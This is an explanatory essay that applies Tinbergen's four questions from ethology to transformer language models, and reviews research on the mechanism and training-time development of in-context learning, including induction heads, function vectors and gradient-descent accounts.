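# Tinbergen's Four Questions Applied to Transformers That Adapt in Context

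## The four questions, and what a transformer is

Tinbergen's four questions are a scheme for explaining behaviour. Asking why an animal does something can mean asking how the behaviour works, how it developed in that individual, what it is for, or how it evolved, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen set out the questions for ethology, the study of animal behaviour, in *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963), and textbooks in that field still teach them.

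Since 2019 researchers have also applied the scheme to machines, but transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and similar language models, fit it awkwardly. A transformer acquires most of its abilities during a long period of training, after which its internal settings stay fixed. Yet it still adapts to its prompt, and does a new task better when the prompt includes a few examples. Its answer therefore depends partly on what happens after training, and it is not obvious which of the four questions covers that part.

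### One behaviour, four explanations

A male white-crowned sparrow sings on a spring morning. Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a biology textbook chapter, starts with much the same case and the question of why a bird sings.

One sort of answer gives the mechanism, which Tinbergen called causation. It explains how the system produces the behaviour now, from its present state and input. The textbook gives two such answers for why the bird sings, and both are right. One is that a change in day length has changed the bird's hormone levels. The other, more immediate, is that air is passing through its specialised singing organ. The hormonal change takes weeks and the passage of air takes a fraction of a second, so a mechanism need not be momentary, and what counts as the bird's "present state" is somewhat flexible.

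Ontogeny is the development of a trait in one individual over its lifetime. A young white-crowned sparrow hears adult males sing in its first few months. When it later begins to sing, its song is rambling and variable, but gradually comes to match what it heard. In the 1960s the ethologist Peter Marler raised young males out of earshot of adults, and they grew up to sing abnormal songs. Early experience, rather than hormones or the singing organ, explains why a sparrow sings the dialect of its own valley and not that of the next one.

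Function is what a trait is for. Nowicki and Searcy, two biologists who work on birdsong, ask how the behaviour enhances fitness, meaning survival and reproduction. Song seems to keep rival males away and to attract females. In the 1970s the zoologist John Krebs removed great tits from their territories in a wood and put loudspeakers in some of the vacant places. New males were slower to move in where the loudspeakers played great tit song. This shows that song has a current utility, a benefit that the trait brings now, whatever its origin. A biologist may also use "function" in a stronger sense to mean a selected effect, which is a past effect of a trait that explains why the trait exists or persisted. A current utility need not be a selected effect. For example, a high-pitched song carries better over city traffic, which benefits the singer, but traffic is too recent to explain why birds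 have high notes in the first place.

Phylogeny is the history of a trait across a line of descent. Songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds learn their songs, whereas doves and chickens develop normal calls without hearing any. The birds that learn are scattered over the family tree, so biologists infer that learned song arose more than once.

One person can explain a sparrow's song by testosterone and another by the defence of territory without disagreeing, provided that they are explaining the same thing. In philosophy, an explanandum is the precise fact that an explanation has to account for. The word "birdsong" covers several such facts: that this bird is singing now, that it sings this dialect, and that male sparrows sing at all. Early experience explains the dialect well but explains very little about why the bird is singing now.

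Before 1963, the biologist Julian Huxley had already listed causation, survival value and evolution as the major problems of biology. Tinbergen added a fourth question, ontogeny, while granting that there is no sharp boundary between ontogeny and causation.

### Two ways of sorting the questions

Two years before Tinbergen's paper, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had drawn a broader distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. His example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer home in New Hampshire on a late August night. Shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air triggered its departure. These are proximate causes, which act on an individual during its life. The warbler also left because warblers eat insects, and birds that stayed north for the winter would have starved. This is an ultimate cause, which acted on earlier generations and shaped the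 hereditary make-up of today's bird. The usual way to combine the two schemes is to class mechanism and ontogeny as proximate, and function and phylogeny as ultimate. People often call the proximate questions "how" questions and the ultimate ones "why" questions.

The four questions also divide by time. Mechanism and function concern the trait as it is now, while ontogeny concerns how it developed over one lifetime and phylogeny how it evolved over many generations. Biologists often show both divisions in a two-by-two table.

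The two ways of sorting the questions are hard to combine because they require different senses of "function". A benefit that song brings today cannot be a cause of the bird's having song, so on the ultimate side of Mayr's division, function has to mean selected effect. But a selected effect lies in the past, and in the sorting by time, function should belong to the present, where only current utility fits. Either sorting can be used consistently on its own, but no single meaning of "function" works for both.

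Both sortings also rely on the clear boundaries of an animal's life. A sparrow's life has a beginning and an end, and we can easily tell which changes happen to the bird and which happened to its ancestors. These boundaries are much harder to draw for a transformer, and understanding why requires knowing roughly how the network runs.

### What a transformer is

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers.

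A transformer receives text as tokens. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model's context is all the tokens it can read when it computes an output. In a chat, the context includes the user's latest message, the earlier turns, and any instructions the company running the service has placed before the conversation.

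A transformer computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A large model has many billions of weights. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from a particular input, so different prompts to the same model produce different activations from the same weights.

A forward pass is one run of the computation from input to output, with the weights fixed. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers taken from a table of weights. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so the vector at each position accumulates information about the token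 and its surroundings.

Attention is how earlier text affects the treatment of later text. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. The layer multiplies xᵢ by three tables of weights and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position up to and including i, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and turns the results into shares that sum to one:

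aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with m running from 1 to i.

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The output at position i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, a blend of the values in which the positions with the best-matching keys count most. If the query at the last position matches the key at position 4 far better than any other key, the share for position 4 is close to 1, and the layer nearly copies the value from position 4 to the last position. A layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own tables of weights, and researchers call each one an attention head.

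Engineers call the shares aᵢⱼ "attention weights", a misleading name because they are activations. The tables that produce the queries, keys and values are weights, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. How strongly each position draws on the others depends on the input, so information can take different paths through the network even though the weights are fixed.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the context, and runs another forward pass. An answer of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes. The software keeps the keys and values from earlier passes in memory to avoid recomputing them, but these are also activations, and they are lost when the software clears that memory.

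Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the network's output is at first noise. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, reads off the probability p that the network assigns to the token that actually comes next, and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln p. If the right token had a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. For each weight w, the software then works out how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then usually add stages that use example dialogues, human ratings or automatic checks of the answers.

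After that they fix the weights and release the model, and many copies can run at once. An instance is one running use of the weights, with its own context and any notes it keeps. What happens to an instance doesn't change the weights unless someone uses its output for further training.

### Learning from the context

Suppose a prompt contains three invented words, each followed by a colour: dornip red, veltch blue, quamo red. The prompt then repeats "veltch" and stops. A competent language model continues with "blue". Because the word is invented, training cannot have stored its colour in the weights. The model took the colour from the context within a single forward pass, in which attention gave the last position access to the earlier "veltch" and the colour beside it.

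If we change the prompt so that "veltch" goes with red, the same weights produce "red". In a new conversation that contains only "veltch", the model has no basis for an answer. In-context learning (ICL) is improvement on a task from information in the context, without any change to the weights. The term became common in 2020, when OpenAI introduced its model GPT-3 and reported that a handful of worked examples in the prompt raised the model's scores on many tasks. Researchers contrast ICL with in-weight learning (IWL), which stores information in the weights through training. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" draws on its weights, and it will do so in every conversation.

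Copying a colour from a few words back counts as learning here because the definition concerns only performance. A model that guesses between two colours is right about half the time, but with the pair in its context it is right nearly always. The examples can also be more complex. In a different prompt, every word that ends in a vowel might be red and every other word blue. If a model then gave the right colour for a word that had not yet appeared, plain copying could not explain it. How the model did so would be a question about mechanism.

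The comparison with the sparrow becomes less apt here. Learning a song changes a young bird's brain, and the change lasts into the next spring, but a model's weights do not change when it picks up the colour of veltch.

### The scheme applied to machines

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applied Tinbergen's questions to machines in general. In an interview that year, Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, the computational social scientist Iyad Rahwan traced the idea to his friendship with Iain Couzin, a specialist in animal behaviour. Rahwan had wondered why Couzin was not studying online bots. He wanted a science that observes machines from the outside, as a field biologist watches a flock. He gave the hypothetical example of self-driving cars that have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents. Among the remaining deaths, one maker's cars kill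 far fewer passengers but twice as many pedestrians. Tests of the car's components would not reveal this pattern.

Rahwan was interested in machines whose behaviour does not follow completely from their design. A washing machine more or less fails this test, but a simple program that reposts messages may pass it, because its consequences are hard to foresee once it interacts with people and other programs. He also remarked that machines behave differently on different timescales, and that builders tend to concentrate on the short ones.

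Rahwan's research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives the four assignments in *Concept 1*, a page on its programme. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) adapts the questions for interpretability, research that tries to explain a network's outputs from its input and internal structure.

| Tinbergen's question | Machines in general, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises the scheme | Neural networks, according to He and colleagues |
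|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The mechanisms that produce the machine's behaviour | The internal mechanism behind the behaviour, already the standard subject of mechanistic interpretability |
| Ontogeny (development) | A process that integrates information from the environment into behaviour | The engineering methods that give the machine its behaviours, such as training data, architecture and supervised learning; also change over its "lifetime", with in-context learning as a possible example |
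| Phylogeny (evolution) | Past environments and human decisions that still influence behaviour | The incentives that shaped the dominant models, including market forces and technical limitations |
| Function | Consequences that make particular machines more or less common in particular environments | The machine's purpose or consequences; why some features of models win out over others |

Tinbergen plays only a small part in the work of He and colleagues, whose main framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished what a system computes, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It may do this by adding decimal digits and carrying, using either mechanical parts or silicon. He and colleagues see no direct link between Marr's levels and Tinbergen's questions, although they point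 to attempts to integrate the two. Both schemes use the word "function", which can cause confusion. At Marr's top level, a network's function is the task it performs, described as a relation between inputs and outputs, rather than a current utility or a selected effect.

He and colleagues grant that function should be easier to settle for a network than for a sparrow, because the network's builder has written down the training objective. But they note that large networks have capabilities well beyond the explicit task of predicting the next word, much as animals have many distinct abilities although evolution "aims" only at offspring. A network may also come to do something other than what its trainers intended. For example, developers trained image classifiers to recognise objects, but when experimenters tested such classifiers on an image of a cat with the texture of an elephant, they found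 that the classifiers relied more on texture than on shape.

Neither version of the scheme gives adaptation in context a separate place. The Institute's summary does not mention it. The summary's wording for development is broad enough to include a prompt as well as a training set, but in 2019 the phenomenon barely had a name, and the typical examples of machine behaviour were news-ranking algorithms, children's toys and autonomous vehicles. He et al. do mention in-context learning, and they put it under development, alongside training data and architecture.

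Training runs for weeks or months and changes the weights, which affects everyone who later uses the model. Adaptation to a prompt may take less than a second and changes only the activations in one instance. He and colleagues rightly put quotation marks around "lifetime", because a set of weights and a conversation have different sorts of lifetime.

A forward pass that retrieves the colour of veltch could be classed under mechanism as well as development, because the row for mechanism covers internal computation. Elsewhere in the same paper, He and colleagues treat in-context learning this way, as a behaviour for which one can seek a mechanism, and they note that more than one mechanism can perform it. They add that a prominent account of the components responsible leaves open why those components accumulate during training, so here they are treating the capacity for in-context learning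 as a trait with its own ontogeny. Part of the trouble, then, is that what is being explained shifts between the model's answer of "blue" to this prompt and its ability to pick up colours from prompts at all.

An older scheme for artificial networks does have a separate category for learning. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of networks that combine artificial evolution with connections that change through experience, treats evolution, development and learning as three separate dimensions, a division that goes back to Sipper and colleagues in 1997. This does not solve the problem for the transformer, mainly because learning in such networks changes the connections, and in-context learning does not. The boundary between development and learning is also blurred, because the review allows that development can count as a form of learning when sensory and motor signals affect it.

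Other headings in the table overlap too. Suppose that customers prefer models that follow examples in a prompt, so companies keep producing models that do it well. Customer demand then answers He and colleagues' question about evolution, which concerns the incentives behind the dominant models. It also answers their question about function, insofar as that question concerns why some features prevail. The Institute's entry for function, consequences that make a machine more or less common, nearly describes selection. Training also fits under more than one heading. He and colleagues list it under development, but when they discuss work that explains a language model's behaviour by the task of predicting the next word, they call the approach "evolutionary", again in quotation marks, and contrast it with the different evolutionary past of humans.

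Two questions remain open. The first is whether change in the context belongs under mechanism, development or a heading of its own. The second is whether the four questions still have four different answers when we ask them about a system whose makers choose its design, training and purpose, rather than about an animal.

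## Mechanism: how a model adapts while its weights stay fixed

When a model answers "blue" to the veltch prompt, the examples can only have changed its activations. Engineers designed the part of the system that holds these activations, so we know exactly where they are and how long they last. But researchers have had to work out by experiment what a trained network does with them, and so far they understand it only in part.

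### Up the layers and along the text

Activations change in two directions. One runs up through the layers at a single position in the text. Each layer adds to the vector there:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ oₗⱼ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, oₗⱼ is the output of attention head j in that layer, and mₗ is the output of the layer's small network. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) use this sum in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* to trace where a model's information about a task comes from. They look only at the attention heads because only heads move information between positions.

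The other direction runs along the text, where each new token draws on the keys and values that the software keeps in memory for earlier tokens. Later text adds to this store but never changes what is already in it. Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token adds 1,024 keys and 1,024 values. The software can rebuild a deleted store by running the same text through the same weights again.

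In a transformer, information can move to a higher layer or a later position, but not to a lower layer or an earlier one. At the ninth token, for example, layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed at the third token, but layer 2 can't. A result from the top layer can reach the lower layers only as an output token, which the model reads on its next pass.

The veltch prompt ("dornip red, veltch blue, quamo red, veltch") uses both directions. If each word is one token and we ignore the commas, a head in an early layer gives nearly all its attention at "blue" to the preceding word, which adds information about "veltch" to the vector at "blue". A head in a later layer turns that vector into a key that in effect means "comes after veltch". At the second "veltch", the later head's query matches this key, and the head copies the value stored with it, which represents "blue". Researchers call the later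 head an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it.

The model does part of this work before it reaches a question. The pairing of veltch with blue enters the store as soon as the model has processed "blue", and it stays there unused if veltch never appears again in the prompt. For the purposes of mechanism, an instance's present state therefore includes a record of what it has read.

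### One step of gradient descent in a single layer

Retrieval works when the answer is already in the context. If the examples are the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3, the context contains no answer to copy. Fitting a line y = wx to the examples gives a slope of 2, and so an answer of 6. One way to find the slope is gradient descent, the method used to train the network. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a single attention layer can do one step of gradient descent without changing its own weights.

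Start with the ordinary calculation. For N examples, take the loss

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

whose derivative is (1/N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At a starting slope of 0, the two examples give ½ × (−2×1 − 4×2) = −5. A step of gradient descent subtracts the step size η times this derivative. With η = 0.2 the new slope is 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3. With η = 0.4 the slope is 2 and the prediction is 6, which happens to be exact.

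Now do it with attention. The construction uses linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the exponentials and the division that make the shares sum to one. The output for a query q is then just c Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ, where c is a constant. Choose the weights so that each example's key is xᵢ, its value is yᵢ, the query is the new input, and c = η/N. For η = 0.2, c is 0.1, and the layer computes

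0.1 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.

For η = 0.4, c is 0.2 and the output is 6. The layer gets the same answers as gradient descent because it computes the same sum. Gradient descent adds up the products xᵢyᵢ, scales the total to get a slope and multiplies the slope by the query. Attention multiplies by the query first and adds up afterwards, so the slope need not appear as a separate number. If the starting slope w₀ is not 0, the value becomes the error yᵢ − w₀xᵢ, and the layer computes the correction to the initial prediction.

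The weights fix the step size but don't store the slope, which the layer computes from the examples in the context. If we replace the examples with (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same weights with c = 0.2 give a slope of 3 and a prediction of 9.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights by training single linear attention layers on regression problems. Each problem had ten examples with ten-number inputs, and every training step used new problems. They tuned the step size of their own construction on 10,000 problems, then compared it with the trained layer. The two made almost identical predictions. After a correction for scale, their weights also matched, and a layer built from the average of the two sets of weights did equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, both got worse in the same way. This is very strong evidence of mechanism because the match covers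 the weights and the errors as well as the answers.

The evidence also comes from a very small system. Stacks of several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. The agreement was looser with standard attention. The construction needs each input and its answer to share one token, which ordinary text doesn't provide. When the experimenters gave input and answer separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. They took this as a sign that the first layer was copying neighbouring tokens together, much as in the veltch prompt, and only the second was doing regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of what large models do.

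### Do language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights performs gradient descent on a given task from the claim that the weights produced by ordinary training on text do so. The regression experiments support the first claim, and they also support the claim that training on regression alone can produce such weights. But the networks in those experiments were trained only on lists of inputs and answers, whereas a language model trains on text that was not written to teach it to learn from examples.

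Some of the mismatch is in the weights. With vectors as long as those in LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices have far fewer. I would not give this difference much importance, because the same computation written in different coordinates would have few zeros.

The constant c is more of a problem because it equals η/N, so it should shrink as examples are added, but it is stored in the weights, which cannot change. If c stays at 0.1 when a third example, (3, 6), is added, the layer predicts 8.4 for the query 3, whereas a gradient step with η = 0.2 would give 5.6.

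Another difficulty is that language models are sensitive to the order of their examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch is not, because it adds up the examples' contributions. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across these orders than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples (models whose weights were updated by further training), even when gradient descent took the examples one at a time.

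They also compared the outputs of a model given up to eight examples in its prompt with those of the same model fine-tuned on those examples and then asked the question without them. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped more between two orderings of the same prompt than between prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on the news task with eight examples and 69% only with 512.

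These results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting a model amounts to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence against the narrower idea that some layers run something like gradient descent on quantities inside the network. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which invites overfitting, while the construction takes one modest step per layer. Shen and colleagues also could not search every subset of weights that might act as the inner model; they tried the value tables of single layers. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

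### The context as a change of weights

Another way to connect context with weights requires no assumption about what training has produced. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a context has exactly the same effect on an output as a certain change to the weights.

Consider one attention layer followed by the small network that works on each position separately, and let W be the first table of weights in that small network. Write A(x) for the attention output at the query x when there is no context, A(C, x) for the output when the context C is present, and D for the difference A(C, x) − A(x). With the context, the small network receives

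W A(C, x) = W A(x) + W D.

We want a change M to the weights that produces the same thing without the context, so that (W + M) A(x) = W A(x) + W D. This requires M A(x) = W D, and one solution is

M = (W D) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|².

Multiplying by A(x) confirms the formula, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|², which cancels the denominator and leaves W D. The formula requires A(x) to be nonzero. Of all the solutions, it gives the smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared entries.

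For example, if W = (2, 1), A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1), the result with the context is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. Changing the weights instead gives the same result. Here D = (0, 1), so W D = 1 and M = (1, 0). The altered weights are W + M = (3, 1), and applying them to A(x) gives 3×1 + 1×0 = 3.

Despite the wording, the network performs an ordinary forward pass and its weights do not change. The identity describes a different computation that would have had the same output. The network never computes or stores M, and when the context is present, it does not compute A(x) either, because A(x) comes from a run without the context. This is why Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit.

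M also depends on the query. Suppose a second query has A(x) = (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The full computation again gives 3, but the weights (3, 1) that worked for the first query give 1. A different matrix, M = (1, 2), changes the weights to (3, 3) and happens to work for both queries. It fails on a third query whose attention output goes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), where the right answer is 4 and the altered weights give 6. In general, no single M works for every query. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the identity to the designs of Llama and Google's Gemma models, and there too no single change absorbs the context for every query. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers predictions at any token position.

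A single fixed change can still approximate the exact changes for different queries. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for a set of sample queries and found the one matrix that best fitted them all. In a one-layer network trained on regression, this matrix fitted unseen queries increasingly well as the sample grew from 1 to 100. However, the experimenters built and inserted the matrix rather than finding it in the network.

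The identity is exact, and in a ten-layer network the two routes agreed to about one part in a million. But it holds for any prompt, with or without examples, and for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which learns nothing from its context. So the identity cannot explain why a trained model is good at the task.

The same goes for its link to gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive changes as tokens arrive have the form of gradient steps, but they grant that any series of additive changes can take that form with a suitable choice of loss. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit weight changes and those from fine-tuning lowered the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, the identity reduces to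 the single gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues. Whether the implied change amounts to learning depends on the weights, so we have to return to what trained models contain.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues searched language models for activations that carry the task. Each prompt gave example pairs, such as words with their opposites, followed by a new word. For each attention head, they averaged the output over many such prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed any rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the earlier prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task.

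A few heads had most of the effect. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues took the top ten of the model's 448 heads, summed their average outputs for a task, and called the result a function vector. They then added this vector to the model's activations about a third of the way up the layers while it processed prompts with no examples.

| Model | Accuracy with no examples | With the function vector added |
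|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures are averages over six tasks, including translation into French and naming capital cities, and they count only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in text very unlike the original prompts. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x about 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and about 55% of the time with it.

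These tests provide causal evidence because the experimenters reproduced the effect of a context in a run that never had the context. A function vector is far too small to contain a French dictionary, so the context contributes a trigger for the translation, and the knowledge of French comes from the weights. This fits the finding that the vector stops working when it is added in the late layers, where too little computation remains for it to trigger.

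A vector averaged over many prompts cannot contain the fact that veltch is blue, because that fact appears in only one prompt. The model must carry it some other way, and the induction head is an obvious candidate.

### Which heads matter

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed the earlier explanation, that induction heads account for in-context learning in general. They had found that these heads appear during training at about the time models begin to use context better, and that removing them from small models impaired in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

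They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they ran each model on random sequences repeated once and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. For the function-vector score, they used the method of Todd and colleagues. The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different, with no overlap in seven of the models, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other.

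Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks. Disabling either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy on prompts with ten examples, and disabling function-vector heads lowered it more. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell no more than when they disabled random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

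This evidence suggests that the performance drop in earlier experiments came from removing a few heads that do both jobs, not from losing induction heads in general. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova to support the older view. In that experiment, removing the top induction heads hurt performance, but Yin and Steinhardt got the same result until they controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of heads.

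The two camps disagreed mainly because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier it is to predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt measured the share of right answers after ten examples. When Yin and Steinhardt applied the earlier measure to their models with more than 345 million weights, the pattern reversed, and induction heads mattered more. So "in-context learning" refers to at least two phenomena, and the mechanism that explains one may contribute little to the other.

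The comparison is not quite even, because the function-vector score selects heads by their effect on correct answers in prompts with examples, while the induction score selects them by where they attend. We would therefore expect the function-vector heads to matter more to answers. Yin and Steinhardt chose heads on some tasks and tested them on others, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias least affects the finding that the larger models can lose most of their pure induction heads and still learn a task from ten examples.

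### How the examples combine

Earlier work on function vectors did not explain how several examples produce one vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, mainly using Gemma 2 2B. They took the vector from each individual prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. They then blocked attention so that the final position could draw on only one example and the query, and repeated this for each example to get a set of partial vectors. A weighted sum of these had a cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the vector from the full prompt, where 1 would mean the same direction. Inserting this reconstructed vector into prompts without examples recovered most of the effect of the original vector.

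This resembles the regression layer, where each example also adds its own term to a sum. But attention always outputs a weighted sum of values, so a sum alone is weak evidence for gradient descent. The weights also depend on what the other examples are, which the simple construction does not allow.

Wang and colleagues showed this with ambiguous examples. Suppose the task is to capitalise words. The pair "Rome, Rome" fits the task but also fits copying, while "river, River" fits only capitalising. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the function-vector heads gave more attention to the clear ones, even when they blocked attention between examples. They could remove the preference by swapping in keys from the other kind of example, so it was already present in the keys. The preference became stronger when they restored attention between examples.

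They then tested which part of that exchange improves the vector. Earlier examples can alter the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, or the values, which are the information attention picks up. They took each part from a run with the exchange or a run without it, tried all four combinations, and found that the more consistent benefit came through the queries and keys. The model processes later examples in the context of earlier ones, and this mostly changes how much each one contributes to the vector.

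This could plausibly explain the order effects that Shen and colleagues reported. With ordinary prompts, the heads favour recent examples, and each example affects only those after it, so moving an example changes both how much the heads favour it and which other examples it affects. However, the two groups used different models, and neither tested the connection.

### Two mechanisms in one architecture

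Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give good evidence that the accounts so far need not be partial descriptions of a single process. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the previous state. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities. The network reads a sequence from an unidentified chain and has to predict the next state.

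The model has two good ways to predict the next state. If the current state is 4, it can find every earlier 4 in the sequence and count which states came next. It can also work out which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's transition table, which its weights store. The second method needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but it works only for chains that appeared in training, while counting also works for new ones.

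Gibson and colleagues found both counting and recognition, and traced the circuit for each by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. In both circuits, the first attention layer adds the preceding state to each position, so that each position holds a pair of states. In the counting circuit, an induction head in the second layer matches the current state with its earlier occurrences and combines the states that followed them. In the recognition circuit, the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and builds a compact summary of which chain it is, which steers the later computation. The summary resembles a function vector in that it selects something the weights already contain. Which circuit a network develops is a question of ontogeny, and depends on how many chains it trained on and for how long.

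Gibson and colleagues show that one architecture can adapt to its context by quite different means. On a long sequence from a familiar chain, counting and recognition give nearly the same predictions, so an observer who saw only the output could not tell which circuit had produced it. These are tiny networks with ten possible states to predict, and the results do not show how a large language model divides its work. They also do not settle the argument about gradient descent. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still lists the gradient-descent account alongside induction heads, function vectors and a Bayesian account that belongs under function.

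## Ontogeny: how training produces and removes in-context learning

Ontogeny is the development of an individual, which here means one network over one training run, from the random starting weights to the final update. (Some researchers compare training with evolution instead, a view that belongs under phylogeny.) The question is why this network can pick up colours from prompts when a network of the same design with a different training history cannot.

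### Testing claims about development

Marler tested the role of early experience by raising sparrows out of earshot of adults. Researchers can run this kind of experiment far more thoroughly on networks, because they control everything a network receives and can retrain it from the same random weights while changing only one thing.

Researchers can also go back to earlier stages of training by using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through a run. Giving the same test to every checkpoint shows when an ability appeared and whether it lasted. Pythia, a family of open language models built for such work, has 154 checkpoints per model size, according to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026).

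In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues found that language models with more than one layer form circuits called induction heads in a short phase early in training, when most of their in-context learning also appears. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts this phase at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in those models. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models began to learn in context, which they normally never do, and the phase came earlier in deeper models.

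The change of architecture matters because two things that appear together may only share a cause. Researchers can also change the training data, or hold part of a network fixed while the rest trains. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used a simple network described by 19 numbers. Three of them grew large during training and together formed an induction head. The head still formed without the other 16, and slightly sooner.

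A component's role may change during training, so experiments on the finished network cannot replace studying it during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct connection from the first layer's attention heads to the output. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but at earlier checkpoints the connection had helped reduce the loss.

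### Bursts, rare items and skew

Nobody designed GPT-3's training to produce in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that the statistics of language were responsible. Words come in bursts, so an unusual surname that appears once in an article will probably appear again soon. Most words are rare, and many change meaning with context.

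To vary these properties one at a time, they trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image that the network had to label. In a "bursty" sequence, three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth. Three others showed a second character, so repeating the most common label would not work. Each character normally kept one label throughout training, so the network could label the ninth image in a bursty sequence either by using the labels in the context or by storing labels in its weights.

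Two tests separated these strategies. The test for in-context learning used characters the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The test for in-weight learning used familiar characters but left the one to be labeled out of the context, so the network had to rely on a label stored in its weights.

Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the first test and worse on the second. With the share fixed at 90%, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the experimenters reached by rotating and mirroring the images. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, and when the drawings of a character varied more. All of these changes seem to have made storing labels harder or less useful,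 while looking back through the sequence still worked.

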